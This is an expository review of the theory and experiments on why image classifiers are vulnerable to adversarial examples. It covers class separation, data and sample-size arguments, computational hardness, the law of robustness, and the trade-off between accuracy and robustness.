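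If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r, because such a change leaves the picture within r of its own class and at least r from every other. For CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.212 would allow an r of 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on changes.

The weak point is the step from a dataset to the full distribution. This classifier has to compare a picture with the whole of each class, including pictures nobody has taken, rather than with a finite set of examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that some dogs may look like cats, and that well-curated datasets mostly leave such pictures out. Their measurements make it hard to blame overlapping classes for failures on these four test sets, but do not prove that the underlying classes are separate.

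### Photographs at several resolutions

Most of this evidence comes from small pictures. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported on both localization and attacks in pictures of different sizes. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 images that a classifier must trace to one of ten image generators. They shrank large pictures rather than enlarging small ones, so that the subject stayed the same while the number of dimensions changed.

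To estimate localization, they drew a box around all the pictures of a class, with its sides along the class's own directions of variation. From the box's volume they calculated

λ = −ln(volume)/n

so that e^(−λ) is the average length of a side, in the geometric sense, where the whole cube has sides of 1. For VegSeed, the average λ across classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, which means that the average side shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. Much of this reflects what all the pictures in a dataset have in common, since the box around the whole of VegSeed also shrank, from a λ of 0.43 to 2.31. But the individual classes shrank faster.

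These values leave the theorem for the cube with nothing to say. Write γ for the mean squared error of a perturbation, which is the average squared change per pixel value, or ε²/n. The density of a class must somewhere reach at least 1 divided by the volume of its box, so the probability that the theorem guarantees is at most

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ))

For large n this is positive only if γ exceeds about λ/π. With λ = 0.80, γ would have to exceed about 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel value by half the full brightness range. Real attacks in the study succeeded with γ between about one ten-thousandth and one millionth, and sometimes less.

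Shafahi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggested that if images lie on a surface with no volume, adding a little random noise to every pixel would give the class a volume and make the argument relevant again. But noise of up to 0.031 in each direction still allows a density of about 16ⁿ, which is far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything about small changes.

The localization estimates have weaknesses. A box can have a measurable volume only if there are more pictures than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 colour picture has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 pictures per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They described this as a numerical device and did not claim that the altered pictures represent the true class. Having barely more pictures than dimensions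 also tends to understate variation in the least variable directions, which would exaggerate localization at the largest size. On the other hand, a box includes corners that contain no pictures, which makes a class look less localized than it is. Moderate errors in the estimates would not make the theorem informative about the attacks on VegSeed at 64 × 64, because the average side of the box would have to be longer than 0.99.

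Their estimates also cover only localization. The other half of the condition for a robust classifier is that the full classes are well separated, which is generally intractable to check for real images.

### Attacks that got easier anyway

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained and attacked 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four defence options (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising), four resolutions and three datasets. They searched for the smallest change to each picture that would fool each network. The table lists the mean squared error, in millionths, at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures that the most robust network had classified correctly.

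| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |

On VegSeed, the typical pixel change fell from about 2.6% of the brightness range to 0.7%. Making a network give a particular wrong label took more distortion than causing any mistake, but the difference shrank as resolution rose. On VegSeed, the mean squared error required for a chosen label was 3.8 times as large at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times as large at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had proved that the relative extra distortion needed to choose the label should vanish in high dimensions, though their proof again assumes that class density stays bounded.

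These attacks got easier only in that they needed a smaller change per pixel value. Total ℓ2 distance increased, on Food-30 from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If class density had stayed fixed, the theorem would have suggested a constant ℓ2 distance and a 39-fold fall in mean squared error, but the measured falls were between about 6-fold and 22-fold. So the theorem doesn't apply to these pictures, although mean squared error did fall, as the theorem predicts.

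The averaging argument for enlarged digits also applies to photographs. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels turns a 256 × 256 photograph into a 64 × 64 one, and cannot increase the mean squared error of a perturbation. A 64 × 64 classifier with this step added is therefore at least as robust on the larger photographs, by that measure, as it is on the smaller ones. On Food-30, the best classifier at 64 × 64 withstood more than three times the mean squared error of the best one at 256 × 256. If the attacks found perturbations close to the smallest that would work, adding the averaging step to the 64 × 64 classifier would have produced a more robust classifier for the larger photographs, though without any accuracy that depends on fine detail. The loss of robustness between those two sizes would then be due to the networks that the researchers trained, not the number of dimensions.

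## The argument that robustness needs far more data

Even if the classes in a set of photographs are dense and well separated, so that a robust classifier exists, the available pictures may be too few to identify it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the best-known argument for this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They began with a network that they had trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified almost all of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. On ordinary test pictures it scored about 87%. The network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on the 50,000 training pictures, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

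### Two clouds of points

To study this failure, Schmidt and colleagues used an artificial task with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. A coin toss picks the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the example is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and the noise in each entry follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so its typical entry is about 1 in size.

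Suppose d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, and σ is 5. The noise in each entry is then typically much larger than the signal, so a single entry points to the right class only about 58% of the time. One labelled example is still enough to learn from. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights w. To classify a new example, it multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total. The signal adds about 3,072 to this total, while the noise typically shifts it by only about 1,400 either way, so the classifier is right more than 98% of the time.

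As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker can shift this total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. These weights are mostly noise from the one training example, and their sizes add up to about 12,500. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can shift the total by about 3,125, which cancels the signal, and robust accuracy falls to just under half. Averaging five training examples removes much of the noise from the weights, so the attacker can shift the total by only about 1,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99%.

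For this method, robust accuracy passes one half at roughly

n = 0.64 ε²σ²

examples. The √d in the argument comes from σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ grows no faster than d^(1/4), and if σ grows at that rate, σ² grows as √d. A photograph of 3,200 × 3,200 pixels has 10,000 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. With σ raised tenfold to match, one example still gives ordinary accuracy above 98%, but it takes about 104 examples to bring robust accuracy to one half.

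A cleverer method might need fewer examples, so Schmidt and colleagues proved limits in both directions. Simple averaging has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

n ≥ 64 ε²√d

provided that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough. In the other direction, suppose that each entry of θ is itself a random draw from a bell curve. Then every learning method, however much computation it uses, has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

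n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d)

An error of one half is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof of the second limit constructs the attack. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the n examples, subtracts it from new examples of one class and adds it to new examples of the other. Anyone who knows only those n examples then cannot tell the two classes apart. The attack works if every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε. This holds when n is small, because the best estimate from little evidence stays close to zero. The same two changes work on all examples and against all learning methods, so adversarial examples in this task also transfer.

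For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, the first formula requires 222 examples. The second gives about 0.05 examples even with σ as high as d^(1/4), or 7.4, so it doesn't rule out any sample size. √d ≈ 55 therefore describes how the requirement grows with dimension. It isn't a count of examples or a prediction that robustness on CIFAR-10 takes 55 times as much data.

A more general version of the result makes it even harder to apply to photographs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) extended it to tasks in which ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples rather than one. Robust accuracy then takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples, for ε below one half. Ignoring constants, with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor exceeds 1 only if n₀ is below 192. The theorem proves that a task can need far more data for robustness than for accuracy,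 but it doesn't give an estimate of how much more CIFAR-10 needs.

### A task where the gap disappears

Schmidt and colleagues also described a task where robustness needs no extra data. In their Bernoulli model, every entry of an example is +1 or −1, and the two classes have opposite patterns. Each entry matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. With 3,072 entries, one example is again enough for 99% ordinary accuracy if each entry matches about two-thirds of the time.

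A linear classifier, which adds up weighted entries as before, again needs many more examples to become robust, and once ε exceeds 3τ, no number of examples is enough. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1. With this nonlinear step, a single example gives 99% robust accuracy too.

MNIST digits are close to this model, since most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range, the same step made no significant difference.

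So the need for extra data depends on the kind of data and on what the learning method assumes in advance, as Schmidt and colleagues said, and is not a general law of high dimensions. They noted that their theorem might not apply to real images if the noise is much smaller than in the model, or if a method starts with information about the kind of θ that real images have. They also suspected that the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues were hard to learn because of the networks used, since that task has only one unknown quantity.

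Their diagnosis for photographs, a shortage of training examples, still implied that more examples would raise robust accuracy on test pictures and narrow the gap between training and test robustness. Their experiments with smaller training sets suggested the same. As the training set grew on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

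### Adding real pictures

Carmon and colleagues provided the first strong test, using unlabelled pictures. They proved that the extra examples don't need labels in the two-cloud model. A classifier trained on n₀ labelled examples guesses labels for the rest. Many guesses are wrong, but the average of the examples, each multiplied by its guessed label, still points in the direction of θ.

They did the same with photographs. They selected 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and excluded any that closely resembled a test picture. They used an ordinary network to predict the labels, then adversarially trained a second network on the old and new pictures together. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 0% under attack, so the extra data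 improved robustness only when combined with robust training.

SVHN allowed a cleaner comparison because its extra images come with labels that the researchers could hide. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 images. Adding another 531,000 images raised it to 86.0% with labels the network had predicted and 86.4% with the true labels, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

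Carmon and colleagues measured these figures with gradient attacks, but they also tested a defence whose minimum accuracy they could certify. The extra CIFAR-10 pictures raised that defence's guaranteed accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, so weak attacks don't fully explain the gain. Additional pictures seem to help less as data accumulates, since the first 100,000 unlabelled pictures produced about half the improvement that all 500,000 did, though Carmon and colleagues cautioned that training settings complicate this comparison.

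### Adding generated pictures

Collecting ten times as many photographs isn't always possible. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) therefore trained image generators on only the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used the output as extra training data. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a newer diffusion model and up to 50 million generated pictures.

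The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack with and without the generated images. The attack budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest. Both groups used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and Gowal and colleagues added another attack.

| Test set | Generated pictures | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer network | 1 million | 54.4% | 60.7% | Gowal and colleagues |
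| CIFAR-10, 70-layer network | 1 million | 57.1% | 63.6% | Gowal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 70-layer network | 1 million, newer generator | 57.1% | 65.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 70-layer network | 50 million, newer generator | 57.1% | 70.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 21.6% | 23.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, generator trained on ImageNet | 21.6% | 31.3% | Wang and colleagues |
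| ImageNet | 5 million | 44.4% | 45.3% | Gowal and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues took their figures for training without generated data from earlier work, and their largest runs made ten times as many passes as the 57.1% baseline, so the number of pictures is not the only difference in that row. Longer training alone would probably not have closed the gap, because adversarial training without extra data suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test pictures starts to fall while the training error is still improving. Wang and colleagues found that generated pictures eliminate this problem. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still calls such pictures arguably the most effective remedy. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models on RobustBench,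 the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, use generated data.

Huang and colleagues then also used the diffusion model's internal features. While adversarially training a classifier, they pushed its features towards those the diffusion model computes when it removes noise from the same picture. This improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, on top of the gain from generated pictures.

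### Whether the data was really too scarce

With more data, robust accuracy rose in every comparison above and robust overfitting decreased, so the forecast was right about the direction of the effect. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) questions how general this is, arguing that extra data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models.

The size of the effect fits the argument less well. In the two-cloud example, five times as much data raises robust accuracy from under half to 99%. On CIFAR-10, eleven times as many real pictures added about 7 points, and the network of Wang and colleagues still failed on 29% of attacked pictures despite using a thousand generated pictures for every original. A shortage of data accounts for part of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10, but these experiments don't show whether more real photographs would remove the rest.

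The results with generated pictures seem to support the view that robust accuracy was low for lack of data, but they also undercut it. The theorem covers every method that starts from the same n examples, including training a generator on those examples and then a classifier on its output. If 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures had contained too little information for more than 47% robust accuracy, or 57%, no generator trained on them could have helped. They contained enough for at least 70.7% against the attacks tried, given the assumptions built into the generator and the networks, and earlier adversarial training was failing to extract it. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, even blurry pictures drawn from a bell-curve model of each class, which add almost nothing that a person could recognize, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*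 (2021) reported a significant improvement without a generator, by altering the original pictures and averaging the network's weights over training.

Some of the apparent evidence for the data claim was therefore evidence about training methods. The two TinyImageNet rows separate these effects fairly well, since the training settings were nearly the same. A generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training images added 1.8 points. One trained on the much larger ImageNet added 9.7, because its output carried information from real photographs that the smaller dataset lacks.

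A need for more data could have made this vulnerability permanent in practice, even though it is avoidable in principle. For small photographs, that need has not prevented progress so far, though it could still limit further gains. Generated data helps least when the generator has too few real examples to learn from, and in those cases the argument that robustness needs far more data still mostly holds.

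## The arguments from computation and model size

More pictures do not help if computing a robust classifier from them is infeasible, or if the networks people train are too small to represent one. Both problems fall under the computation claim and people often confuse them, but they depend on different mathematics.

### Enough data, too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argued that the obstacle to learning robust classifiers could be computation and is probably not data. They first proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner can identify it from relatively few examples by brute force. The learner measures every candidate classifier's robust error on the examples and keeps the best. A bad candidate can look good only by luck, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The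 number of examples required therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

In the two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, there are essentially 2ᵈ candidates, so the required number of examples is at most proportional to d. But with d = 3,072, there would be more than 10⁹²⁴ candidates. For photographs, "relatively few" examples could still mean a great many. If a generator network produces each class, the bound on the number of examples grows with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers.

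The main result of Bubeck and colleagues is a task on which every fast algorithm in the statistical-query model fails. In this model, a learning algorithm can only query the average of some function over all the data, and it receives the answer to within a precision τ. Gradient-based training fits the model because each step uses an average over examples. Estimating an average to within 0.001 takes about a million examples. Bubeck and colleagues allowed queries far more precise than any real dataset could support, and proved that learning a robust classifier would still take exponentially many queries.

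The construction hides the difference between the classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. Both classes follow the same bell curve in every other direction, but in the hidden directions each follows its own comb, a distribution concentrated near a few separate values. In the simplest case, one class takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability. The other takes the value 0 two-thirds of the time, and otherwise −1.73 or +1.73 with equal probability. The two classes share no values, so anyone who knows the direction can separate them, even after small changes. But both combs have an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average cube of 0, like the bell curve. Combs with more values can match more of these averages. A query therefore provides almost no information unless it tests nearly the right directions, and there are exponentially many sets of directions to try.

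So far the task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues then added one more coordinate, equal to 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can now easily learn the task from that coordinate, but an attacker who can change it by more than ρ can make it useless, leaving only the combs. Ignoring constants, the hidden difference can withstand changes of up to nearly √(ln d), while the examples have length about √d. In 3,072 dimensions these are about 2.8 and 55.

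### Tasks built from cryptography

A task that is hard for statistical-query algorithms might still be easy for some other algorithm. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, covered all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

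Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of outputs of a pseudorandom generator with 500-bit seeds. The outputs are so sparse that fewer than one random string in a billion lies within 100 bits of any of them. A classifier that compares each string with every possible output, and accepts anything within 50 bits of one, is robust to 50 changed bits. But it is infeasible to run because it has to check up to 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and no efficient classifier can do much better than guess.

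To make the robust classifier fast too, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognizable. The secret was the two prime factors of a large number. A classifier with the factors built in is efficient, but a learner with only examples would have to break the cryptographic assumption to do better than chance. As before, an extra bit reveals the label, which makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

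Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this construction. The trapdoor identifies only unaltered outputs, so the classifier has to undo the attacker's changes by trying every combination of changed bits. In a 1,000-bit string, there are about 167 million combinations of up to three changed bits, and more than 10²³ of up to ten. They solved this with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the original string after many changes. Their classifier is fast and withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, yet learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

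Another construction uses linear equations whose answers contain random errors. In this construction, a learner can efficiently learn to generate new examples of both classes and still be unable to find a robust classifier. The gains from generated pictures on CIFAR-10 are therefore an empirical finding about photographs, and would not carry over to every task with a good generator.

### Whether natural tasks are like this

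All these tasks are artificial, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn said the most important open question was whether their thesis applies to natural data. They expected this question to be difficult to answer, partly because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that natural tasks are this hard. They proved that, conversely, if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function, and so provides a basis for secret-key encryption. If the task also has some natural properties, it provides a weak form of public-key encryption too. Cryptographers work hard to find such problems, and Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification were one. They offered the optimistic interpretation that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task,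 an efficient method can find it, but researchers have yet to discover that method.

The converse covers only an extreme kind of hardness, as they acknowledged, in which a single efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to chance. CIFAR-10 does not fit this at the usual perturbation budget, since the best adversarially trained networks stay far above chance against the attacks tried. Photographs could still be hard in a milder sense, in which each further gain in robustness requires much more computation than the last. Neither the constructions nor the converse addresses this. Both also treat any polynomial amount of computation as feasible, although it can be more than any computer on Earth could perform.

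Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) takes any problem whose classifier is vulnerable to changes in a few entries and constructs a related one where adversarial examples are just as common but efficient attackers rarely find them. This too is a designed task, and there are many efficient attacks on image classifiers.

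### Fitting noisy labels with a smooth function

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) made the argument from model size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that a model with too few weights cannot be both smooth and closely fitted to noisy data. This holds whatever method produced the model, so the argument does not depend on a robust model being hard to find.

Labels are noisy if the input does not fully determine them. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and annotators get 5% of them wrong at random. The best possible prediction for an input whose true label is +1 is then 0.9, the average label that such inputs receive. Its mean squared error, called the noise level σ², is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. No function can have a smaller error on new data, so a model with a training error clearly below 0.19 has memorized some of the annotators' mistakes. A model interpolates the data if it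 matches every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

By the law of robustness, any model with p weights that fits n examples in d dimensions to below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

√(nd/p)

when inputs have a length of about 1. The formula omits logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and on how far below it the training error falls.

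The simplest case has inputs spread evenly over a sphere and labels chosen by coin toss. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before anyone draws the data. Because the sphere is concentrated, the function is close to its average almost everywhere. The share of points where it differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2L²)). To fit the labels, it must equal +1 at about half of the n points and −1 at the other half. At least one of these values is 1 or more away from the average, so the function must be far from its average at about n/2 random points. Ignoring constants, the probability of this is at most

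exp(−nd/L²)

A model can represent many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If a computer stores each weight in b bits, p weights can represent at most 2^(bp) functions. The probability that at least one of these functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and fits the labels is no more than 2^(bp) · exp(−nd/L²). This is close to zero unless bp is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p) if b is constant. The full proof replaces the bits with a fine grid of weight settings and covers labels that are only partly random.

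CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so nd is about 154 million if all 3,072 dimensions are counted. A model with 1.5 million weights would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10 to memorize noise. Its output could then fall from +1 to 0, the boundary between the labels, over a distance of 0.1. Under the formula, a constant of 1 would require about 154 million weights.

However, the Lipschitz constant measures only the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels while its average slope is extremely small. Such a function could be almost flat except for narrow spikes around some training points, and an attacker who started from a typical test picture might never reach a spike. A large Lipschitz constant therefore permits adversarial examples near most inputs but doesn't prove that they exist.

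### What the law assumes

The proof requires inputs that are concentrated, or that come from a limited number of groups, each of which is concentrated. It is uncertain whether photographs meet this condition, because error sets expanded slowly in the measurements of Prescott and colleagues. Separate groups of photographs could still be concentrated even if the whole dataset is not. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) showed that a weaker, exponential form of concentration is enough, and extended the law to models with several outputs and to certain dependent samples.

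The law also requires that the weights not be extremely large. Otherwise a single weight could select among a vast number of functions, and the number of weights would not indicate how many functions a model can represent. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with such large weights that violates the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common design, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor.

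Finally, the law applies only if the labels are noisy and the model fits the noise. If the labels were exact, a small smooth function might match them all. The law also places no limit on a model whose training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke pointed to experiments on robust overfitting in which stopping adversarial training early helped. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not avoid the limit, because the law applies to the small network in nearly the same form.

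### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion that they called highly speculative. They used an effective dimension for d instead of the number of pixel values, because pictures probably vary in far fewer independent ways. The table shows their estimates, with the effective dimension for ImageNet worked out from the other figures.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
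|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, n | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per picture | 784 | about 200,000 |
| Effective dimension, d | 15 to 150 | about 700 to 7,000 |
| Minimum weights for a smooth fit, nd | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| Weights in robustly trained networks by 2021 | 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

In the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. The predicted minimum is closer to these sizes than the classical rule of one weight per example, which gives about 10⁴ weights. But the smaller successful networks lie below the predicted range. The law omits constants and the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, so agreement to within a factor of ten is weak support for the law.

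Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were 10 to 1,000 times too small. That estimate depends almost entirely on the data's effective dimension. They also cited a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would lower the minimum to about 6 × 10⁸ weights, a size researchers had already trained. They preferred a larger value because, under the law, data of dimension d on a small sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r². A dimension of 40 with a radius of 0.1 would count as 4,000, but nobody has measured the corresponding radius for photographs.

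The comparison also mixes different quantities. The law concerns training error and the steepest slope in ℓ2 distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images under an ℓ∞ budget. Even if the higher estimate is right, the required size would make a robust ImageNet classifier expensive but not impossible, because language models with more than 10¹¹ weights already exist.

### Data that is not concentrated

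Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the concentration assumption. For any data inside a ball of radius 1, in any norm, they proved that a model that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(n/p)

The factor d disappears because it came from the concentration of the sphere. On this bound, a smooth fit might require only about as many weights as there are training pictures. Wu and colleagues thought this matched practice, where about 10⁶ weights can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and 10⁷ to 10⁸ can robustly fit ImageNet. But robustly fitting the training set does not guarantee robust accuracy on new pictures. One law puts the minimum for ImageNet at about 10⁷ weights and the other at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, so together they give little guidance on how large a robust network has to be.

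Their other bound, n^(1/d), applies to models of any size. When n points lie in a d-dimensional ball, some of them must be about n^(−1/d) apart, and if noise gives two neighbours opposite labels, any function that fits both must be steep between them. Wu and colleagues concluded that very large datasets can harm robustness, but the effect is tiny in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10 in its full 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and the constants in the published theorem reduce the guaranteed minimum to less than 0.002. The bound grows without limit only if the number of examples increases faster than exponentially with the dimension.

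### From training error to attacks on new pictures

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked on part of it. An attacker who can move an input by ρ can change the output of a model with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lρ. If the model's ordinary training error is R, its training error under attack is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, its error under attack is at least the noise level σ². The gap between the two is at least

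σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

If the noise level is 0.19 as before, the training error is 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, then the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training set and at least 0.19 on new data. A smooth model that memorizes noise therefore looks more robust on its training set than it can be on new data.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive limits on the Lipschitz constant. For all functions with a given constant, the limit grew as n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found. For only those functions with small error, it also depended on the attacker's budget. These limits do not directly involve the number of weights, and More and colleagues ran no experiments, so their work doesn't establish how large a network must be to stay accurate under attack. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) addresses that question more directly by proving a version of the law for classifiers rather than for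 models that predict numbers. It shows that classifiers again need on the order of nd weights to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions.

### Large networks need not be smooth

Every version of the law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant. With enough weights, this minimum becomes too low to matter, but the actual constant can still be very large. Wu and colleagues state that a large number of weights is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit.

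A function can fit its training data smoothly, with as many parameters as the law requires, and still be useless as a classifier. Bubeck and Sellke constructed such a function in their proof that the law is nearly the best possible. It has a smooth bump at each training point, whose height is that point's label, and is zero at distances of 1 or more from every training point. It takes n(d + 1) numbers to specify, fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But in high dimensions, a new random point on the sphere is about 1.4 from every training point, so the function returns zero for almost all new inputs.

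Experiments also show that size helps but is not enough. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points when they replaced a 28-layer network with a 70-layer one, but both networks had adversarial training. With ordinary training, the network of Carmon and colleagues had no robust accuracy.

The law also makes the required size grow with the number of training examples, but it applies only to networks that have memorized the noise in their training labels. Wang and colleagues trained on a thousand generated pictures for every original one. If the formula applied to those pictures, the minimum size would have risen about a thousandfold, yet the same 70-layer design became more robust. This doesn't contradict the law, because a network trained on 50 million pictures has probably not memorized the noise in their labels.

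## The argument that models rely on non-robust features

A group at MIT started from what classifiers learn successfully, whereas the arguments from geometry, data, computation and model size start from what classifiers get wrong or fail to learn. Photographs may contain what the group called non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network that learns these patterns does better on ordinary test pictures and worse under attack.

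### A task where accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In their artificial task, each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 numbers. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the others follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and average ηy, where η is small.

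Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or about 0.054. The first number alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of any one of the other numbers is right only 52% of the time, but their noise mostly cancels when a classifier averages them, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the average. An attacker who can change every number by 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of each of the other numbers from ηy to −ηy, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses their average to 0.1%. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the first number.

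By their theorem, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first number gets 95% on both.

The limit exists because some attacked examples look exactly like ordinary examples of the other class. After the attack, 95% of class +1 examples have a first number of +1 and weak features that point to −1. So do 5% of ordinary class −1 examples, the ones whose first number is wrong. A classifier can't tell these two groups apart, so it can get one right only by getting the other wrong. Because 95% is 19 times 5%, the classifier gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it gives up.

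The existence claim is true for this task in the sense that no classifier is both 99% accurate and 99% robust, even with unlimited data. Even an observer who knew the exact distribution would be fooled, because after the attack the evidence favours the wrong class. But the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the reliable feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could use the first number alone and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

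Photographs therefore force the same trade-off only if the features that survive an attack are not enough to determine the label. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that these features are enough, at least in four standard image datasets. Human vision also seems to be a counterexample to the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from these patterns and would lose it under adversarial training.

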